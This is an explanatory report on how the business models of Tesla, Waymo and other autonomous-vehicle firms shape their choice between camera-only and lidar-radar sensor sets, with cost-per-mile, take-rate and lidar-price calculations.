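# How business models and incentives shape the choice of sensors in autonomous vehicles

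## The sensors and the ways of earning money from automated driving

An autonomous vehicle is a car in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and watching of the road. Companies disagree about which sensors the software needs to measure the car's surroundings. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, relies on cameras and leaves out lidar. Engineers on each side give technical reasons, but the two companies also earn money differently. A part that adds a few hundred dollars to a car matters more to a firm that sells nearly half a million cars a quarter than to one that keeps its cars and charges for every trip.

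### What the sensors measure

A camera captures colour and print, so a car needs one to tell a red light from a green one or to read a road sign. But it depends on light from elsewhere. Low sun or oncoming headlights can wash out the image, and at night a pedestrian in dark clothes may barely show up. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the sensor dispute, cites two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas drove into the sides of white trailers that the cameras had not picked out against a bright sky. The 2016 crash is weaker evidence against using cameras alone than it looks, because that car also had a radar, although its software used the radar only to confirm what the camera had found. Better evidence is the investigation that the US road-safety regulator opened in October 2024, after four crashes in which Teslas running the company's driving software met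 sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

Lidar fires a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and converts the delay into a distance. A pulse that returns after one microsecond has travelled about 300 metres, so the object is 150 metres away. Pulses sent in many directions build up a "point cloud", a three-dimensional map of surfaces. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives its lidar a range of up to 300 metres all round the car. Lidar works equally well in darkness because it supplies its own light, and it registers a solid object even when the software cannot identify it. However, it cannot read the words on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Rain, snow and fog obstruct the pulses, and very reflective signs can distort the point cloud. Waymo (2026) describes reducing this distortion in its newest lidar.

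Radar sends out radio waves. The delay of the echo gives an object's distance, and the shift in its frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding. Radio waves pass through fog, rain and dust that would stop a laser pulse, which makes radar the most dependable of these sensors in bad weather. An ordinary car radar can detect a large object ahead and measure its speed, but it gives little information about the object's shape. Waymo uses a more detailed kind, called imaging radar, that also measures the size of objects.

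Much of the argument between the camps comes down to distance. A camera image is flat, so software has to work out depth. One method compares pictures from two cameras a known distance apart. If the cameras have focal length *f* and sit a distance *B* from each other, and an object's image shifts by *d* between the two pictures, the object lies at

*Z* = *f* × *B* / *d*.

For a distant object *d* is tiny, so a small measurement error causes a large error in the distance *Z*. That error grows with the square of the distance, so it is four times as large at 100 metres as at 50. Lidar's error stays roughly constant across its range. A single camera can instead estimate distance by comparing successive frames, but that takes time. Miller gives the example of a car that comes over a hill and finds a stopped vehicle. Lidar measures the distance as soon as the hill no longer blocks the view, while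 a camera system may need several frames. Modern neural networks, which are programs trained on examples, reduce the problem by estimating depth from other cues, such as the usual size of a car, but the geometric limit remains.

Sensor fusion combines data from different kinds of sensor into one picture of the surroundings. Waymo uses short-range lidars to attach exact distances to what its cameras record, which matters when a passenger opens a door or a cyclist passes close by. The benefit in bad weather can be modest. Miller describes a Waymo car that met dense fog in San Francisco, found a place to pull over and suspended the trip. The extra sensors allowed the car to stop safely but not to continue through the fog.

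### From many sensors to cameras alone

The first cars to drive themselves at speed on public motorways used only cameras. In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes sedans with two pairs of cameras each, and the cars kept their lane and overtook other traffic at up to 130 kilometres an hour. A year later his team's system drove 95 per cent of a 1,600-kilometre journey. The system measured distance by comparing frames. It failed when another car cut in sharply, because it needed several frames to locate that car, and at 130 kilometres an hour a car covers 36 metres every second.

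Research then moved towards more kinds of sensor, largely through contests that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran for driverless vehicles. In the first, in 2004, no entrant finished the 142-mile desert course; the best, a modified Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, got 7.4 miles. Five vehicles finished the following year. The winner was Stanford University's Stanley, a Volkswagen with five laser scanners on its roof, a colour camera and two radar antennas. Miller credits fusion for the change, and his view is supported by the fact that the Humvee had also carried cameras, lidar and radar in 2004. Stanley's advantage lay in software that merged the sensors' readings into one consistent model, though another year of work presumably helped all the teams. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city with junctions, parking lots and other traffic. Carnegie Mellon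 won with Boss, a Chevrolet that carried eleven lidars, four radars and a set of cameras, worth more than $250,000 in all.

Sebastian Thrun, who had overseen Stanley, led the self-driving project that Google started in 2009. The project used lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps from the beginning, and became Waymo in 2016. Its rivals at the time, Cruise, Argo AI, Uber and Aurora, also chose sensor fusion.

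Tesla broke with the practice in the same year. From October 2016 it built its cars without lidar, using eight cameras and a computer that it described as sufficient for full self-driving. Deep learning had made this more plausible than in Dickmanns's day, because since 2012 neural networks had become very good at finding cars and pedestrians in images. Tesla also argued that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so a car should manage with cameras and a computer. The 2016 cars still had a forward radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. Tesla stopped fitting the radar in 2021 and began dropping the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Miller reports that it quietly brought a radar back in late 2023, but other accounts of the same hardware describe an all-camera system. Automated driving that perceives the road with cameras, without lidar or radar, is called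 camera-only.

### Who watches the road

The term "self-driving" covers systems that require very different things of the person in the car. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) summarises the usual standard, SAE J3016, as running from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Three of these levels matter for the choice of sensors.

At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road the whole time and is responsible for what happens. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 despite its name. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states in a footnote that FSD requires active driver supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". At Level 3, eyes-off driving, the human may look away under set conditions, such as on certain motorways, but must take over when the car alerts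 them. At Level 4, driverless operation, the car needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers.

Level 5 would mean driving anywhere, and no robotaxi service does that. Amazon-owned Zoox calls its robotaxi "L5" and its test cars "L3", but The Robot Report points out that these names do not match the standard, since a vehicle confined to a mapped zone falls short of Level 5.

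The level of automation affects the choice of sensors because it determines what must happen when a sensor fails. If glare blinds the camera of a Level 2 car, an attentive driver can brake. A Level 3 car must keep driving safely for the seconds it takes a distracted driver to take over. A Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on, so it must at least be able to stop safely by itself. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to dozens of carmakers, follows this logic. According to Miller, it uses cameras and basic radar for simple assistance and adds more sensors as the level of automation rises. Its robotaxi platform has two separate systems, one with cameras and one with lidar and radar, and either can drive the car without the other.

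Tesla offers driverless rides with the same camera-based approach that it sells to private owners as driver assistance. By July 2026 it was running cars without a human supervisor in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, while its service around San Francisco still had a safety driver. Its driverless record is short so far. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026) reports, from the company's results, that Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September. Waymo had reached nearly 200 million by February.

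### Four ways of earning money

The oldest way to make money from automated driving is to sell the car. Tesla still earns most of its revenue this way. Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) puts automotive revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $20.56 billion out of $28.05 billion, or 73 per cent, on 486,532 deliveries. A carmaker that sells this way can use driving features to attract buyers and charge nothing extra for them. Chinese firms have gone furthest. Since 2025 BYD has put its driver-assistance system into cars that cost about 70,000 yuan, roughly $10,000, and XPeng has sold its P7+ with driver assistance as standard and no subscription, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *特斯拉三季度归母净利润同比降43%，马斯克称消费者今天能买到的车里FSD无真正对手* (2026). The maker then has to recover the cost of every sensor from the price of the car or from additional sales.

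The second way is to sell the software separately, which Tesla also does. Owners pay for FSD by the month or, in some markets, all at once. In China the only choice is a single payment of 64,000 yuan, nearly 1.8 times the list price of Huawei's top driver-assistance package. Tesla counted 1.74 million active FSD customers at the end of September 2026, 67 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure includes people who bought the software outright, although it is often reported as "subscriptions".

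The most important number in this business is the take rate, the share of a maker's cars whose owners pay for a given feature. More than three quarters of the new Teslas delivered in North America in the third quarter came with FSD, up from just over 55 per cent in the second. The rate across all Teslas is far lower. Paying customers amount to about one in six of the roughly 10.2 million cars the company had delivered by the end of September, though some of those cars have been scrapped and many are in countries that have not approved the software. Yet every one of the recent cars carries the cameras, whether or not its owner pays to use them for FSD.

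The third way is to keep the car and charge for rides. By September 2024, Waymo had been charging passengers for more than two years, while Zoox's vehicles were still limited to a one-mile route between two of its California offices and the area around its Las Vegas office (Fortune, 2024). Waymo's revenue depends on how many paid trips each vehicle makes over its life, so it benefits directly from sensors that last and that let the car work in more places and worse weather. It is now replacing its modified Jaguars with a purpose-built van, the Ojai. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) puts the number of vans in service at about 300.

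Tesla began offering rides in adapted Model Y cars in 2025, and since September 3, 2026 it has also carried passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Musk expects almost all Cybercabs to stay in Tesla's own fleet (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one*). A few will go to private buyers, on terms that mix three kinds of revenue in one vehicle. The car costs $29,990 plus $299 a month for an "autonomy subscription" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*). The subscription is compulsory, and the car drives itself only in the parts of Texas and Florida where Tesla runs its robotaxi service (Potter, *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*). The first month is free, so the fee would come to about $17,600 over five years, more than half the price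 of the car. The fee may fall, since Musk has already called it excessive.

The fourth way is to supply other companies. Mobileye sells carmakers hardware and software together. Wayve, a British startup, develops driving software for carmakers to build into their own models. A supplier does not pay for the sensors on each car as a carmaker does, and it gains customers by working with whatever sensors they are willing to buy. Wayve's approach suits a supplier because it does not insist on cameras alone. Like Tesla, Wayve trains neural networks to turn video directly into driving commands, but some of its vehicles also use radar.

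The table sets out the main sensors and revenue of five companies, with separate rows where one company uses different sensor sets.

| Company and product | Sensor set | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, cars for private buyers | Eight outside cameras, no lidar | Car sales, then FSD purchases and subscriptions |
| Tesla, Cybercab | Cameras, no lidar or radar | Rides in Tesla's own fleet; some sales with a monthly fee |
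| Waymo, older Jaguar cars | 29 cameras, 5 lidars, 6 radars | Rides |
| Waymo, Ojai van | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars, microphones for sirens | Rides |
| Zoox, robotaxi | Cameras, lidars, radars and heat-sensing infrared cameras at the four corners | A ride service, with Amazon as owner |
| Mobileye, driver assistance | Cameras and basic radar | Sales to carmakers |
| Mobileye, robotaxi platform | Cameras in one system, lidar and radar in another | Sales to carmakers and fleet operators |
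| Wayve, driving software | Cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors, with radar in some vehicles | Software for carmakers |

Some of these counts are more reliable than others. The Ojai count is Waymo's own, from the announcement of its sixth-generation system (Waymo, 2024). The Jaguar figures come from Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, which puts the overall cut in sensors at 42 per cent. Miller counted eight cameras on a Tesla in late 2025, but left out the bumper camera that Tesla began fitting across its range that October.

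Waymo dropped more than half of its cameras from one generation of its system to the next, but only one of its five lidars. It needed fewer cameras to cover the same view because the new ones have a resolution of 17 megapixels. Waymo earns its money from rides, but it evidently considered the cost of its hardware too, and it chose to save on cameras, the cheaper kind of sensor.

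## What a sensor set costs per car sold and per mile driven

Neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes what it pays for sensors, and Miller calls such figures commercially sensitive. The debate over cost therefore relies largely on two outside estimates from 2024: $12,700 for all the cameras, lidars and radars on one of Waymo's fifth-generation Jaguars, and $400 for the cameras on a Tesla. The difference of $12,300 a car comes to a few cents a mile over a taxi's working life, and to about $20 billion across all the cars Tesla sells in a year.

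### Where the estimates come from

The two figures are poorly sourced. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture-capital firm, gives both in *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate* (2025) without naming the original source. Its *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025), published a month earlier, attributes them only to "one 2024 report". A chart in the later article credits Bloomberg, and a newer estimate for Waymo's next generation of sensors is also credited to Bloomberg, so Bloomberg is the likely origin.

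Tesla's $400 is easier to believe than Waymo's $12,700. It comes to $50 for each of eight cameras, and the blogger sscheele guesses about $500 for the whole set in *Robotaxi Economics*. Waymo's figure is harder to check because the company talks about savings but not prices. Waymo (2020) announced that its fifth-generation sensors cost half as much as the previous generation. Brad Ideas' *Waymo's 6th-Generation Robotaxi Is Cheaper. How Cheap Can They Go?* reports that Waymo declined to say how much it had saved on the sixth generation.

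Waymo attributes part of the savings to its new, sharper cameras. The car needs fewer of them, and Waymo says each costs about the same as an ordinary car camera. The company also saved by moving more of the processing onto its own chips, which replaced several separate components, and by buying lidar and radar as their prices fell across the car industry.

The newer estimate for the sixth-generation sensors is $9,300. It is third-hand, since *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*, an article in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, took it from a Reddit post about Bloomberg's reporting. The article's own budget for the sensors is $10,000, which its writer calls "basically made up". The writer thinks a good lidar may now cost $1,000 or less, and cameras and radars a few hundred dollars each at most.

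A third figure covers Waymo's whole self-driving system, which the company calls the Driver. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* puts the sixth generation at less than $20,000, not counting the vehicle. The article describes this as a cut of more than half from the fifth generation, which would put the older system above $40,000. But an earlier Electrek article gave "more than 50%" as the saving from the fifth generation, which fits what Waymo announced in 2020. The $20,000 is usable as a rough ceiling, but the $40,000 may come from applying that earlier saving to the wrong generation.

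### The cost per mile in a fleet

A company that keeps its cars pays for the sensors once and earns money with them for years. To turn the purchase into a cost per mile, suppose that the company borrows the price of the sensors, *S*, and repays it in *n* equal yearly payments of *P* at an interest rate *r*. A payment after one year is worth *P* / (1 + *r*) today, a payment after two years *P* / (1 + *r*)², and so on. Together the payments must be worth what the company borrowed:

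*S* = *P* / (1 + *r*) + *P* / (1 + *r*)² + … + *P* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ

Adding up the series and solving for *P* gives

*P* = *S* × CRF, where CRF = *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1).

CRF stands for capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price that falls due each year. If the car drives *M* miles a year, then

cost per mile = *S* × CRF / *M*.

This calculation assumes an interest rate of 10 per cent, a life of five years and 50,000 miles a year, which are round numbers, not company data. The CRF is 0.264, so the $12,300 gap costs $3,245 a year, or about 6.5 cents a mile. Dividing $12,300 by 250,000 miles without interest gives 4.9 cents a mile, so interest makes up about a quarter of the cost.

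The sensor gap of six and a half cents a mile is small beside the other costs of a robotaxi. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* that the total is about $1.40 a mile for Waymo and $0.81 for Tesla. On those figures, sensors account for about a ninth of the difference. Sacra works from outside both companies, so its totals could be well off. But sensors would account for the whole difference only if the sensor gap were about $112,000 a car, or if the cars drove only 5,500 miles a year. The gap is even smaller relative to fares, at 4 cents a kilometre against the $5.72 a kilometre that Electrek reported for a Waymo ride in February 2026.

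The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of roughly $125,000 for a complete Ojai and $200,000 for a complete Jaguar. Sensors would make up 7 per cent of the Ojai's price, at $9,300, and 6 per cent of the Jaguar's, at $12,700. The bare Ojai costs around $38,000 and the bare Jaguar $75,000, so the cheaper body saved Waymo about $37,000 a vehicle, while the cheaper sensors saved about $3,400.

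It Can Think puts the total for the same van much lower, at about $75,000: $40,000 for the body, $10,000 for sensors, $14,000 for the computer and $10,000 for assembly. Even of this smaller total, the sensors are about 13 per cent. For the RT6, the robotaxi of the Chinese company Baidu, MacroPolo (2024) calculates that lidars at about $276 each make up just over 7 per cent of the vehicle's cost. Sacra puts Baidu's robotaxis at $28,000 to $30,000 each, so the lidars come to about $2,000 a car, or one cent a mile on the assumptions above.

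In Brad Ideas' *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, Brad Templeton reports a conversation with Zoox co-founder Jesse Levinson, who thought special sensors were less of an obstacle for a purpose-built robotaxi than for a consumer car because a robotaxi is heavily used and charges good fares. Templeton adds that launching quickly mattered more to robotaxi companies than cost. He argued in 2022 that lidar could already detect most obstacles reliably, while nobody knew when cameras would. If a robotaxi takes in about $100,000 a year, as sscheele roughly estimates, it earns $12,300 in 45 days, so a company that expects lidar to bring its launch forward by more than a couple of months has little reason to economise on it.

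### What would change the result for a fleet

The 6.5 cents depends on four inputs, and none of them is certain. The table changes them one at a time and then together.

| Case | Extra sensor cost | Miles a year | Years | Interest | Cents a mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $12,300 | 50,000 | 5 | 10% | 6.5 |
| Newer estimate for Waymo's sensors | $8,900 | 50,000 | 5 | 10% | 4.7 |
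| Half the mileage | $12,300 | 25,000 | 5 | 10% | 13.0 |
| Sensors last three years | $12,300 | 50,000 | 3 | 10% | 9.9 |
| Money costs twice as much | $12,300 | 50,000 | 5 | 20% | 8.2 |
| Low mileage, short life and costly money | $12,300 | 25,000 | 3 | 20% | 23.4 |
| One lidar at its price in the early 2010s | $75,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 10% | 39.6 |
| A private car | $12,300 | 12,000 | 12 | 10% | 15.0 |

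Mileage matters most, because halving it doubles the sensor cost per mile. The cost per paid mile also doubles if a car drives 50,000 miles a year but carries a paying passenger for only half of them. Together, the three unfavourable assumptions bring the gap to 23 cents a mile, more than a third of the difference Sacra finds between Waymo and Tesla. Sensors would therefore add noticeably to the costs of a ride company with idle cars and expensive loans.

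The early-2010s row uses the price Contrary Research gives for the time when Musk first called lidar too expensive. At that price, one unit would have added 40 cents to every mile, and five would have added almost $2. Musk's objection was reasonable then even for a taxi fleet, though Google was already using lidar in a research project that did not yet have to cover its costs.

Competition could also make a few cents matter. Miller points out that Americans take more than 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, and that serving them all would eventually require millions of driverless cars. For a fleet of one million, the $12,300 gap would add $12.3 billion in upfront spending and, by the calculation above, about $3.2 billion a year. While Waymo has few driverless rivals, it can pass this cost on to riders. If fares fell to near the cost of running the cars, a rival with equally safe but cheaper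 cars could undercut it.

A private car drives far fewer miles a year than a taxi but lasts longer. Over a twelve-year life, its sensors cost 15 cents a mile (last row), a little over twice the taxi's figure. Mileage therefore explains only part of the difference between the two businesses. The rest comes from what each mile earns. The taxi's sensors help to replace a paid driver on every trip, but the same sensors save no wages in a Level 2 car, because its owner still has to watch the road.

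### The cost per car sold

A carmaker buys the sensors when it builds the car and has to recover the money from the sale or from later sales to the owner. Tesla delivered 1,636,129 cars in 2025. Spending an extra $12,300 on each would have cost $20.1 billion, nearly as much as Tesla's automotive revenue of $20.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

That calculation exaggerates what Tesla would face. Nobody proposes to put 29 cameras and five lidars on a Model Y, and a company ordering 1.6 million sets a year would not pay the price that Waymo pays for a few thousand. A single forward-facing lidar is more realistic. Lidar prices had fallen for a long time by 2025, when the Chinese maker Hesai was charging about $200 a unit and its American competitor Luminar about $500, according to Contrary Research. Putting one on every Tesla that year would have cost $327 million at $200 each, or $818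 million at $500. The smaller sum is 1.6 per cent of one quarter's automotive revenue. Cost is therefore a very strong argument against copying Waymo's sensor set, but a much weaker one against adding one cheap lidar.

Comparing 6.5 cents with $20 billion is also misleading, because the first is the cost for one mile and the second is for a year's production. A taxi company that bought 1.64 million of Waymo's sensor sets would pay $20 billion too, but Waymo's entire fleet, about 2,500 vehicles in February 2026, carried only about $31 million of extra sensors. The fairer comparison is between the cost of the sensors and the revenue from one car. Tesla's automotive revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $42,000 per car delivered, and $12,300 is 29 per cent of that. A robotaxi that takes in $100,000 a year for five years earns $500,000, and $12,300 is 2.5 per cent of that.

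Tesla intends to keep most Cybercabs and charge for rides, so the fleet formula applies to those cars as well. A $200 lidar on a Cybercab that drives 50,000 miles a year would cost about a tenth of a cent a mile, so the price of one sensor does not explain why the car has no lidar. Waymo's full sensor set would be harder to justify, because its $12,300 cost is 41 per cent of the $29,990 that Tesla charges private buyers for a Cybercab.

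### From the cost of a part to the price of a car

Buyers pay more for a part than the carmaker does, because the price also has to cover assembly, warranty repairs, engineering, the dealer or sales network, and profit. Templeton, in Brad Ideas, estimates that a part adds two to five times what the carmaker pays for it to the list price. He gives no source for this range, which is higher than the usual official estimate. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has long multiplied manufacturing cost by about 1.5 to estimate how much a fuel-economy rule will add to the price of a car.

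The estimates may differ partly because NHTSA's multiplier applies to the full cost of making and fitting a component, whereas Templeton seems to start from the cost of the part alone. NHTSA's multiplier is also an industry-wide average, and a new sensor brings engineering and testing costs that an average part does not. A multiplier of 1.5 is probably safer for a mature part that a carmaker buys by the million, and one above 2 is plausible for a sensor in its first years on the market.

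The choice of multiplier doesn't change the conclusion for Waymo's extra sensors, which would add about $18,000 to the price of a Tesla at 1.5 and $25,000 to $62,000 at 2 to 5. It matters more for a $200 lidar, which would add $300 at NHTSA's ratio of 1.5 but up to $1,000 at the top of Templeton's range. Few buyers would notice $300 on a $42,000 car, but on one of BYD's $10,000 cars, $300 is 3 per cent of the price and $1,000 is 10 per cent.

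sscheele argues that lidar at $1,000 or more would have kept Tesla out of the market for cars below $50,000, where it sells almost everything it makes. The description of the market is right, since the Model 3 and Model Y were 97 per cent of Tesla's deliveries in 2025. The conclusion is too strong. At a multiplier of 1.5, a $1,000 lidar adds $1,500, which is uncomfortable on a $42,000 car but hardly fatal. At 5 it adds $5,000, and then sscheele has a point.

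A ride company avoids the mark-up because it never sells the car. It does have to finance the sensors, and over five years at 10 per cent the payments total 1.32 times their price. That is less than even NHTSA's multiplier, so the same part costs a robotaxi operator less than it costs a car buyer, before counting miles driven. But not every carmaker passes the cost on. When XPeng includes driver assistance at no extra charge, it may be accepting a thinner profit on each car in the hope of selling more.

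### When only some owners pay

A carmaker that sells driving software separately has another difficulty, since it fits the hardware to every car but only some owners pay to use it. Suppose it builds *N* cars with hardware costing *S* each, and a share *a* of the owners pay. The hardware costs *N* × *S* in total, and the number of paying owners is *a* × *N*. Each of them must therefore contribute

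(*N* × *S*) / (*a* × *N*) = *S* / *a*.

As the worked figures show, the formula depends only on the cost of the hardware and the take rate, not on the size of the company.

| Share of owners who pay | Each payer's share of a $200 lidar | Each payer's share of $12,300 of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | $12,300 |
| 50% | $400 | $24,600 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $61,500 |
| 5% | $4,000 | $246,000 |

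Tesla's price for FSD in China is 64,000 yuan, or about $9,000. Even if every buyer paid it, it would not cover $12,300 of sensors per car. It would cover a $200 lidar on every car if one buyer in 45 paid. These comparisons count only the sensor hardware, not software, computing or support.

At a take rate of 20 per cent, each subscriber must contribute $1,000 to cover a $200 lidar on every car. The capital recovery factor over five years at 10 per cent converts this to $264 a year, or $22 a month, assuming the owner subscribes for all five years. If an owner cancels after three months, they have paid $66, and the remaining subscribers have to make up the rest.

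The formula also shows why cheap cameras suit this way of earning money. Tesla's cameras cost perhaps $400 a car. If one owner in six pays for FSD, each payer has to cover $2,400, and if three in four pay, each has to cover $533. The true amount is lower because the cameras also serve features that every owner gets, such as automatic emergency braking. If those features are worth *b* to the company on each car, each payer has to cover only (*S* − *b*) / *a*. The same adjustment would apply to a lidar that improved emergency braking for every owner.

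A company that already sells the software without lidar would earn most of its software profit anyway, so whether lidar pays off depends on the additional customers it brings in, not on the average contribution. If the company makes a profit of *m* on each paying owner, adding a sensor to every car pays off only when it raises the take rate by more than *S* / *m*. With a $200 lidar and an assumed profit of $5,000 per payer, that is 4 percentage points, or about 65,000 more buyers a year at Tesla's 2025 volume. At a profit of $1,000 it is 20 points, which would be very hard to achieve by changing a sensor unless the change made a new feature possible. If lidar allowed the company to sell eyes-off driving, for instance, many more owners might pay, and each might pay more.

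A carmaker can avoid dividing the sensor's cost by *a* if it fits the sensor only to cars whose buyers order it, since every sensor then has a paying owner. But other owners can't subscribe later, because adding a lidar to a finished car costs far more than building it in. The factory also has to make two versions of the car. A robotaxi operator doesn't face this choice, because every car in its fleet uses its sensors on every trip.

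### Which sensors a driverless car could lose

These sums compare complete sensor sets, but an engineer who wants to save money usually looks for single parts to remove. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (November 2026), Tiago Simão Ferreira of the Federal Institute of Minas Gerais in Brazil and Farzad Fallahi of the University of Luxembourg present a method for doing this. The method considers a cheaper design only if it first passes every safety requirement, no matter how much money it would save.

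The method starts with the conditions in which the car has to drive: by day, at night, in rain, in fog, at junctions and among pedestrians. For each condition it lists the abilities the car needs, such as detecting objects or measuring their speed. Then it goes through the possible faults, from a dirty sensor to a failed brake, and specifies what the car must still be able to do after each one. Depending on the fault, the car must either keep driving with reduced ability or come to a safe stop. For example, it has to retain 70 per cent of its normal perception to keep driving, but only 50 per cent to stop.

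Each sensor gets a score between 0 and 1 for each ability, and bad conditions reduce the score. For detecting objects, a camera scores 0.75, a lidar 0.90 and a radar 0.75. Fog multiplies these by 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, which leaves 0.34, 0.54 and 0.68. The method combines the scores *q* of the separate sensors with the rule

combined score = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)(1 − *q*₃).

One camera, one lidar and one radar together score 0.90 in fog, although none scores above 0.68 alone. The rule gives each extra sensor a smaller benefit than the one before. A design has to pass for the whole car and separately for the front, rear, left and right, so a good view ahead cannot make up for a blind spot behind.

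Ferreira and Fallahi compared component costs for a hypothetical Level 4 car with 18 main components, eight of them sensors. They gave a camera a relative cost of 1, a radar 2.5, a lidar 6, a computer 8, and each steering or braking unit 4. They also added allowances for fitting, testing and maintenance, so removing a part does not save its full price.

The starting design failed its own test when the car had to keep driving after sensor failures. Its worst shortfall was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog with the radar out of action. It passed once the car could respond to camera, lidar and radar failures by stopping. Even then, the only single part that Ferreira and Fallahi could remove was the rear camera, one of the cheapest components on the car, and they could not remove any two parts together.

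Moving and merging sensors worked better. The best result came from transferring half of the rear lidar's function to the front lidar and then removing the rear one, which cut the lifetime cost by 5.55 per cent. When Ferreira and Fallahi varied their cost assumptions 5,000 times, this change always saved money, with a median saving of 4.8 per cent and a minimum of 0.7 per cent. The saving depended most on the price of lidar.

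The cost weights offer a rough check on the estimates for Waymo. By these weights, the Jaguar's 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars come to 74 units, and the Ojai's 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars come to 52. Scaling the $12,700 down in proportion gives about $8,900, close to the newer estimate of $9,300. The smaller number of parts would then explain the whole fall, even if no part became cheaper. Since Waymo reports that its lidars and radars did become cheaper, either $9,300 is too high or the weights are wrong. The 16 cameras Waymo removed weigh more than two and a half times as much as the one lidar, so by these weights removing the cameras saved more money.

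All the model's inputs are invented, including the sensor scores and cost weights, and Ferreira and Fallahi warn against applying their savings to real vehicles. The best saving depends on letting the car stop after four kinds of sensor fault instead of driving on, but the model leaves out the cost of those stops, which matters especially for a ride company. A stopped robotaxi loses its fare, needs someone to recover it and may block a street. If the 5.55 per cent saving applied to a $20,000 self-driving system, it would come to about $1,100 a car, or $290 a year at the interest rate and lifetime used above. A robotaxi with revenue of $100,000 a year takes in about $270 a day, so one extra day off the road each year would cancel nearly all of the saving.

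## Why lidar became cheap, and what a sensor costs beyond its price

In a 2017 speech reported by IndustryWeek, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said a single top-of-the-range lidar cost more than $75,000 when Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In the third quarter of 2026, Hesai, a lidar maker based in Shanghai, took in about $199 for each unit it shipped. With lidar this cheap, the stronger arguments against it concern costs beyond the purchase price.

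### From $75,000 to $200

The expensive early units came from Velodyne, a Californian audio company that turned to lidar after its founder, David Hall, entered one of the DARPA contests. Its best-known model spun 64 lasers on the roof of the car to scan in every direction. *5 Things to Know About the Future of Google's Self-Driving Car Company* (Korosec, 2017) reports that Google's project used Velodyne's sensors until 2012 and then designed its own. Waymo (2017) said that a single lidar had once cost more than the car carrying it, and that its own design had cut the cost by more than 90 per cent, which implies a figure below $7,500. Waymo made these units for itself, so there was no selling price to check the claim against.

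Velodyne was also cutting its prices. Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne drops LIDAR cost with eye toward autonomous vehicle deployment* (2018) reports that the price of the VLP-16, a smaller model with 16 lasers, fell from $8,000 to $4,000. Hall said Velodyne could pass on savings because demand had grown and it had added capacity.

Chinese makers brought the price down the rest of the way. According to Nikkei Asia's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong with USD 200 model*, Hesai set out in 2022 to develop a $500 lidar with several carmakers, the chip company Nvidia and the German parts maker Bosch. It struggled to get below that price, so it began making its own lasers, receivers and drivers (the circuits that fire the lasers). The resulting sensor, the ATX, went into mass production in 2025 at about $200. The Star's *China's Hesai to halve lidar prices next year* (2024) reported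 that the ATX would be half the price of Hesai's existing model, the AT128.

The best evidence on lidar prices in 2026 is in company filings, which give revenue and units shipped but not prices. Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter results, reports shipments of 729,673 lidars and lidar product revenue of $145.2 million. RoboSense, Hesai's main Chinese rival, sold about 719,200 lidars for 958 million yuan in the first half of the year, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

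| Period | Lidar | Price or cost per unit | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Top-range unit | Over $75,000 | Krafcik's recollection |
| 2017 | Waymo's own design | Under $7,500 | Waymo's internal cost |
| 2018 | Velodyne VLP-16 | $4,000 | Selling price |
| 2024 | Hesai AT128 | About $400 | Twice the announced ATX price |
| Third quarter of 2025 | All Hesai lidars | 1,790 yuan, about $250 | Revenue divided by units |
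| First half of 2026 | All RoboSense lidars | 1,332 yuan, about $196 | Revenue divided by units |
| Third quarter of 2026 | All Hesai lidars | 1,334 yuan, $199 | Revenue divided by units |

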